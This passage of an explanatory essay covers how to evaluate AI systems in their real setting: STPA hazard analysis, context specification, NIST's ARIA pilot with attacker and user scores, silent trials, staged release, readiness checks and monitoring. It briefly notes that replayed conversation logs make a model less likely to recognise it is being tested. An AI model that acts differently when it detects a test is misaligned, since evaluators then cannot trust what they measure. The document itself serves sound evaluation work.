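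Such a comparison can give a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone has missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, so she probably found about half of all hazards, which puts the total at 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing. The estimate assumes that the two work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Two software engineers would probably both overlook the start date of a claim, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. A caseworker would be a better second analyst because she would be less likely to miss the same hazards as an engineer.

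### Whose losses count

STPA starts from losses but gives no rule for choosing them. Two analyses that followed its steps correctly started from different losses. In Mylius's example, all six are losses to the AI company, such as its intellectual property, reputation and money, though he notes that a full analysis might include others, such as harm to national security. In de Troya and colleagues' analysis, the main losses are a resident's benefits and her ability to contest a decision.

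A finance department might want to add "the city pays people who are not entitled" to the list of losses for the chatbot. The manager could reduce that loss by having the chatbot refer more people for checks, but this would lengthen the queue and worsen the loss to entitled residents. STPA makes this conflict visible but cannot settle it, as with Amsterdam's dispute over home visits.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the result and that careless analysts can leave social harms out. They argue that a written list of losses at least lets people challenge omissions. That helps only if the people who would object get to see the list. A city could publish it before the analysts start the second step, while adding a loss is still easy.

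### Systems that change every month

An analysis done in January may be out of date by June because the chatbot has changed. STPA links each cause to an action and each action to a hazard, so analysts can update the analysis without starting again. If the vendor begins updating the chatbot more often, they can review the rows that involve the vendor without revisiting the caseworkers' decisions.

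That works for changes to a known action, but a new version may add new actions. For example, an update that lets the chatbot submit forms by itself would solve the problem with start dates, but it would also let the chatbot file claims with false information before a resident has read them. The safety case must require the vendor to tell the city before changing what the chatbot can do, and to let the manager refuse the update. A city that rents a general-purpose model through a vendor may not get these terms, because the model's developer may not tell the vendor about changes in advance.

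People's behaviour changes even when the system is not updated. Caseworkers who have found the chatbot's summaries accurate for six months will read them less carefully. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, recommend regular audits to detect this kind of decline before it causes harm. Audits take staff time that is also needed for other work, so Rasmussen's account of drift applies to them, as it does to any other precaution.

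Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to machine learning, mostly in vehicles, ships and robots. All but two modelled only the system in operation and left out how developers collected the data and trained the model.

### Whether it prevents accidents

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison with older techniques it found all the causes that the others found and many more, and took less time and money. Qi and colleagues report that all 31 papers in their survey produced safety requirements, four produced test cases and another four produced new system designs. The survey does not record whether any of these led to fewer accidents.

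None of the four studies of AI measured accidents either. They show that analysts can apply the method to AI and use it to identify plausible hazards, including some involving managers, auditors and complaints procedures, which a model test leaves out. The studies are not fully independent, because Dobbe is an author of two of them and Barrett and colleagues consulted Mylius. The number of hazards identified is also only a proxy for safety, because an organisation that spends its budget on many unlikely scenarios may neglect the few that matter.

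Direct evidence that STPA reduces incidents would require a large trial. If 10 percent of public-service chatbots caused a serious incident each year and STPA halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 chatbots with the analysis and 430 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Aviation and other industries adopted the method without such a trial, based on the reasoning behind it and experience with individual systems. That is a sensible basis for trying it on AI, particularly where the alternative is an unstructured workshop. Engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby, who want safeguards outside the model, also need a way to find out where those safeguards should go.

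Independent researchers could run a cheaper test. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those who used STPA found the cause. To repeat this with AI, the researchers would give two groups of analysts the plans for a system that later harmed people, ask one group to use STPA and the other to work as AI companies usually do, and see which group found the actual cause. They would have to avoid famous cases that the analysts would recognise, such as the Tempe crash.

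## Learning about the setting before and after release

The analysts of the benefits chatbot could ask any caseworker when the city starts paying benefits. Other facts about a setting take months to collect, and some do not exist until people start using the system, so a team needs different methods at different stages of a project.

### Watching the work and inviting people in

Before building anything, a team can send a researcher to watch the work. This takes a few weeks of her time and the consent of the people she watches. She can learn facts that nobody writes down because everyone on site takes them for granted, such as that Thai nurses could not darken examination rooms for photographs. But she can miss rare problems. If a problem comes up in one visit in 50, she has a 36 percent chance of never seeing it in 50 visits. She also sees the work only as it was before the new tool changed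 it, which is why Penda's staff sat with clinicians again after launch.

A team can also design the system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Participants can explain what they would count as harm, which the team cannot learn just by watching them. Critics object that much participation is token. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, sorted such participation into eight levels. She called three of them, including consultation, tokenism because they let people speak but give them no power to make anyone act on what they say.

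By that standard, Amsterdam's Participation Council had a token role, because the city went ahead with its welfare pilot after the council asked it to stop. But a committee of 15 has no obvious right to overrule an elected government. A fairer test may be whether participants can name something the team did differently because of them. Participation also takes time, and people with the least time, such as single parents with two jobs, are likely to drop out first unless someone pays them.

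Even sincere participation can end too early. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) observe that teams use participatory methods mainly to design systems, not to evaluate them. For example, a team may respond to a nurse's worry by making an on-screen warning clearer, but never measure whether the problem she worried about happened.

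### Turning a worry into a measurement

Holmes and colleagues propose *context specification*, in which a team turns what matters to people in one setting into defined things to measure, which they call *constructs*. Over-reliance is a construct because nobody can observe it directly, so the team has to decide which observable events count as evidence of it.

The team first reads documents such as policies, process maps and logs, and interviews people who make decisions about the system, use it or are affected by its results. It groups their concerns into constructs and describes a *linking mechanism* for each, meaning a path from what the system does to what happens to people. The team then writes a short Context Brief that lists what to measure and whether a test on a computer is enough or someone has to observe the workplace. It chooses metrics only after the brief is written.

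The paper's example is an invented railway with 1,000 employees. It wants software that ranks applicants for the job of rail operations controller, with a chatbot that HR staff can ask about candidates. One of the worries leads to a measurement roughly as follows:

| Step | In the railway example |
|---|---|
| Worry | Do staff rely on the tool too much and lose important skills? |
| Construct | Over-reliance |
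| Linking mechanism | Staff are short of time and trust the top-ranked applicants; the chatbot's summary shapes how they see a candidate |
| What to observe | How often staff override a ranking, and in which direction; whether they read the summary or the application first |
| Open question | Whether anyone records the overrides |

The open question about over-reliance could justify the whole exercise, because the railway can easily add a field for recording overrides to the software before launch. Without those records, it will not be able to measure over-reliance later. Even with them, the override rate is only a proxy, since staff who accept 98 rankings in 100 may be careless or the rankings may be good. To tell these apart, the railway needs to know which rankings were wrong, but it will never see how rejected applicants would have done the job.

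The example also shows how a concern can get lost. The initial worries include who benefits from such tools and who bears new risks, and the paper lists applicants among the people affected. But the sample brief names only HR screeners, a hiring manager and someone from operations, and none of its questions concerns fairness to applicants.

Holmes and colleagues accept that an invented case cannot replace a real one. They also warn that many organisations lack the skills for this work and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Language models can summarise the documents and replace some interviews when direct contact is difficult, but learning about time pressure and informal workarounds usually requires talking to people.

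### The ARIA pilot

The strongest kind of test gives the system to real users and measures what happens to them, as the British and Kenyan trials did. Few developers run such tests. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers searching for trials found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the United States had authorised by December 2025.

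The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted a smaller programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application with scripted prompts, with people who try to break its rules, and with ordinary users. It is meant to measure "contextual robustness", which extends robustness to real circumstances and users' expectations. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications.

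The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. A TV guide had to avoid spoilers, which stood in for confidential information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. As NIST (2025) describes, ordinary users chatted with each application until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators also assessed 508 conversations. Even people found this difficult, and in one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators could not decide in 111.

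*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, with 19 ordinary users and 51 attackers. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its task. The overall score is the highest of the three.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
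| Attackers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns cannot be used to rank the models, because each application used a different model for a different task and the scores have no margins of error. The meal planner scored much worse in the scripted test than in ordinary use, while the other two applications scored better. So a developer could not correct the scripted scores by a fixed amount, as was also the case with the examination questions in the British trial.

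The meal planner's script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one for a vegetarian and one that asked for them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may differ from what people ask.

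NIST's detailed scores are evidence against the first explanation. Annotators answered the same five questions about both kinds of conversation, and their average risk score was 6.30 for the scripted conversations and about 2.8 for those with ordinary users. The experts also saw fewer faults in ordinary use. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the conversations themselves, though the scripted sample was small.

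The TV guide's score shows how fragile such small tests are. The calculation represents users' opinions by the median of five ratings, which were 5, 5, 5, 1.67 and 0. Using the mean instead would lower the ordinary users' score from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the attackers' 3.55 would become the overall score.

ARIA's test also did not observe what ordinary users did afterwards, although they reported in a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. The programme continues, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

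### A standing panel of users

Reva Schwartz, first author of *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) and a co-author of the work on context specification, now wants to test with far more people. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) presents the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Thousands of people would use commercial AI systems remotely for set tasks and report what they did, including when they ignored an answer, corrected it or gave up. Software would run the same tasks with scripted conversations. Comparing the two would show how much the results depend on variation in how people use a system, which most tests treat as noise.

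In one example, transport companies want to know which steps in routing and customer notices can run without a person. The tool might complete every step in scripted runs, while panel members abandon it whenever a delay affects two routes at once. The companies would then know to keep a dispatcher for those delays.

Panels are expensive, so FRAME would share the cost among sponsors, who could propose questions but would not control methods or publication. It would protect private data by simulating workplaces instead of observing real ones, for example by recruiting qualified nurses for a simulated task. This is also the plan's main weakness, because a nurse doing the task at home has no patient waiting and has not spent six months dismissing false alarms. Repeated sessions, which Schwartz and Waters also plan, might reproduce some of the fatigue those alarms cause. So far they have published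 a design but no results.

### Running a system that nobody acts on

In a *silent trial*, a system runs on live data in the real workplace, but the people working there do not see its outputs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted at admission how long each child would stay. For six months in 2024, the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians, and the researchers then compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

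*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using silent trials to check, as well as accuracy, whether the necessary data are available, how long the model takes to respond, and how often patients fall outside the group it was designed for. Some of these problems are hard to see in old records, because someone has usually filled in the missing fields by the time researchers use them.

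To run a silent trial, the hospital has to connect the model to its own systems and get approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States, an ethics board can usually expedite its review but must decide whether the software counts as a medical device. A silent trial is still much cheaper than a randomised trial, and *AI as an intervention* recommends doing the silent trial first.

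No formal guidelines exist for silent trials in healthcare. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 suitable studies from 2015 to 2025. Researchers differed widely in what they called the trials, how they described them and why they ran them, so a hospital cannot assume much from the term alone about what they checked.

Staff do not see the output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether they would act on it, and Kenyan clinicians often did not. *TRIAGE* therefore separates silent tests from tests in which staff see the output. Silent tests can detect distribution shift without affecting care, while tests in which staff see the output can also detect alert fatigue and over-reliance.

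Withholding the model's alerts from doctors also raises an ethical problem. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis the doctors have missed, researchers who read the outputs as they arrive know of a possible danger and are not telling anyone. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that this complicates informed consent. Withholding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they are any good. That defence weakens as evidence accumulates in their favour, so a trial needs a fixed end date and perhaps a rule about which alerts justify telling the doctors.

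### Releasing in stages

After a silent trial, a team can release the system to one clinic or a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. The team should decide beforehand what result would make it stop the release. Otherwise it may come to accept worse and worse results, as NASA did with the O-rings.

The stages also have to be large enough to reveal rare failures. Suppose a city gives its benefits chatbot to 500 residents, who have one conversation each, and agrees to stop at the first case of seriously wrong advice. If the chatbot gives such advice once in 1,000 conversations, it has a 61 percent chance of passing. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the city would need about 3,000 conversations, and someone who knows benefits law would have to read them.

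A stopping rule can also be too sensitive. Suppose the city compares complaints with the old service every week and withdraws the chatbot if the difference is so large that chance alone would produce it in only 5 percent of weeks. Over 12 weeks, a harmless chatbot would have a 46 percent chance of being withdrawn. Medical researchers avoid this problem with *adaptive trials*, which they can change or stop early under rules that account for repeated checks. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends borrowing from these designs for clinical AI.

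Staged release works poorly for slow harms, since a three-month stage will not reveal a change in caseworkers' habits that takes a year.

### Whether the institution is ready

An institution can fail a stage for reasons unrelated to the model. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs to find those who might need follow-up. The team had data and an early model within two months. Expanding data collection to more schools took over six months more, because the team had to negotiate access at each site and fit the work into the school calendar.

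The other project used recordings of children reading aloud to identify those at risk of learning difficulties. The team had dropped its original idea for the project because the data did not exist. Before wider use, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see a child's score, protection against stigmatising labels, and a formal route for referring children to specialists.

From these cases Legara and colleagues derive five areas to check before a release:

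- approvals, working routines and training
- access to representative data
- qualified people who can review the outputs and overrule them
- money for maintenance after the pilot
- a legal basis for collecting and sharing the data

The check produces a decision rather than a score: stop, continue internal testing, run a limited pilot or release more widely. Some gaps rule out any release, and unclear legal authority to share children's data might be one of them. Others, such as too few trained operators, may only limit the size of the release.

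The third area is probably the easiest to underestimate. If a screening tool flags 100 children a month in a district whose nurses can see only 20, the other 80 are labeled but get no appointment, and a more accurate model would not help them.

The proposal is based on two projects that its authors took part in, and they write that independent teams need to test it elsewhere. Neither project has reached wide release or shown that the check leads to better results for children. An institution could also use the list to postpone a useful tool indefinitely, which would harm children whose problems go unnoticed in the meantime. A deadline for closing each gap would reduce that danger.

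### After release

Monitoring should detect changes in the model, the users or the world. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation and medicines, which have established systems for reporting accidents and side effects. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. In healthcare, many authors recommend naming someone responsible for each model and planning how to retire it, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

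A successful warning system is hard to monitor because it helps prevent some of the events it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 10 of these cases. The records then show 10 correct alerts instead of 20, so the model appears to have become less accurate. The hospital could compare these patients with those on a ward without alerts, but it would have to justify withholding them there.

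Incident reports cost little and can explain how something went wrong, but they don't show how often failures happen, and they miss harm that builds slowly. Feedback buttons have similar faults. Schwartz and Waters warn that such feedback arrives late and can come from an unrepresentative group, since people who have stopped using a product no longer press its buttons.

Chatbot developers can also learn about the setting by recording real conversations. To test a new model, they can take a past conversation, remove the old model's last reply, let the new model write one and score it. The test then contains the incomplete and badly phrased messages people really send, and the model may be less likely to recognise it as a test. But it covers only one reply, because the user's next message was an answer to the old model and may make no sense after the new one's reply. The log also doesn't show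 what happened after the conversation, such as whether someone with a headache went to hospital.

The risk to privacy is hard to avoid, because the details that make a conversation useful as a test can also identify the person. A message about a headache is more realistic if it includes the user's age, medicines and home town. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, addresses part of the problem by using a language model to summarise conversations without private details and group similar ones. Staff can then see patterns and learn which subjects to test without reading what individuals wrote, but a summary can't replace the original message in the test. Asking for consent, as the researchers who collected WildChat did, protects people better but leaves out everyone who refuses, perhaps including those with the most sensitive questions.

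### Which practices have outcome data

Only a few of these practices have been tried in a way that measured what happened to people:

| Practice | Best evidence | Did anyone measure the effect on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with real users | British and Kenyan randomised trials | Yes, including users' decisions in Britain and patients' health in Kenya |
| Adjusting a tool on site and coaching staff | Penda's rollout | Partly; errors in the notes fell, with no clear change in patients' recovery |
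| Silent trials | 75 studies in one review | No, since nobody acts on the output |
| ARIA | A pilot with 70 testers | Only users' impressions |
| Institutional readiness | Two school projects | No |
| Context specification | An invented railway | No |
| FRAME | A published plan | No |

Trials and silent trials are also measurements, so a good result in one is evidence about the tool it tested. It doesn't show that organisations that run such trials cause less harm than those that don't, because none of these studies compared organisations. This gap matters more for expensive methods. Common sense is enough reason to try a week of watching caseworkers, but a permanent panel of thousands should require evidence that it finds problems cheaper methods miss.

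### Millions of settings and a new version every few months

All these methods suit one system in one place. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users with different purposes, and its developer may replace the model before a study of it is finished. The British trial, published in 2026, tested models from 2024. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer could reasonably object that the setting and the model would have changed by the time it understood the setting.

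A developer that cannot study every use of a model could study only the riskiest ones. Suppose a model has 10,000 kinds of use and the developer can study 50 of them for each version. Choosing 50 at random would cover, on average, half a percent of the harm. If 100 uses cause 80 percent of the harm in equal shares, and the developer knows which they are, studying 50 of them would cover 40 percent of the harm. This gain depends entirely on knowing which uses are riskiest, and past incidents are an incomplete guide to that. FRAME would let organisations with similar tasks share a trial, so that the same budget could cover more uses.

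Another answer is to share the work with deployers, as European law partly does. A hospital can observe how its own nurses use a system more easily than a developer can observe every hospital. NIST is working on guidance for this. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which it opened for comment in August 2026, helps organisations design tests around their own risks, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026).

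New versions also cause problems for deployers. If a hospital finishes a silent trial in March and the developer changes the model in June, the trial results become much less useful. The developer could help by announcing changes and keeping the old version available for a few months. The hospital could then run the new version silently beside the old one and switch when the results were good enough. A small clinic may not have the staff to do this, and a person who uses a chatbot at home has no deployer to test new versions for them.

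A developer can also limit the permitted uses, so that it has only a few settings to learn about. It might, for example, forbid customers to use the model to decide welfare claims until someone has tested it for that purpose. Such limits work better with business customers, who sign contracts and can lose access, than with the public, who will describe their symptoms to a general chatbot whatever its terms allow. If the chatbot refuses to discuss symptoms, people who then see a doctor instead may be safer, but those who can't get an appointment lose a source of help. With an open-weight model, the developer can write the same limits into a licence but can do little to enforce them.

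Much of what a team learns in the field is about people rather than the model, so new versions are less of a problem than they first appear. In Jackson's terms, a new version changes S but may leave much of E unchanged. For example, a better model does not by itself make people mention more symptoms in their first message. A developer can keep incomplete messages from earlier users and use them to check within a day whether each new version asks about the missing symptom.

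Facts about how people respond to a model go out of date sooner than other facts about the setting. Doctors may check a better model less carefully, so a team has to measure over-reliance again after a large improvement, even if the new version does better on every test.
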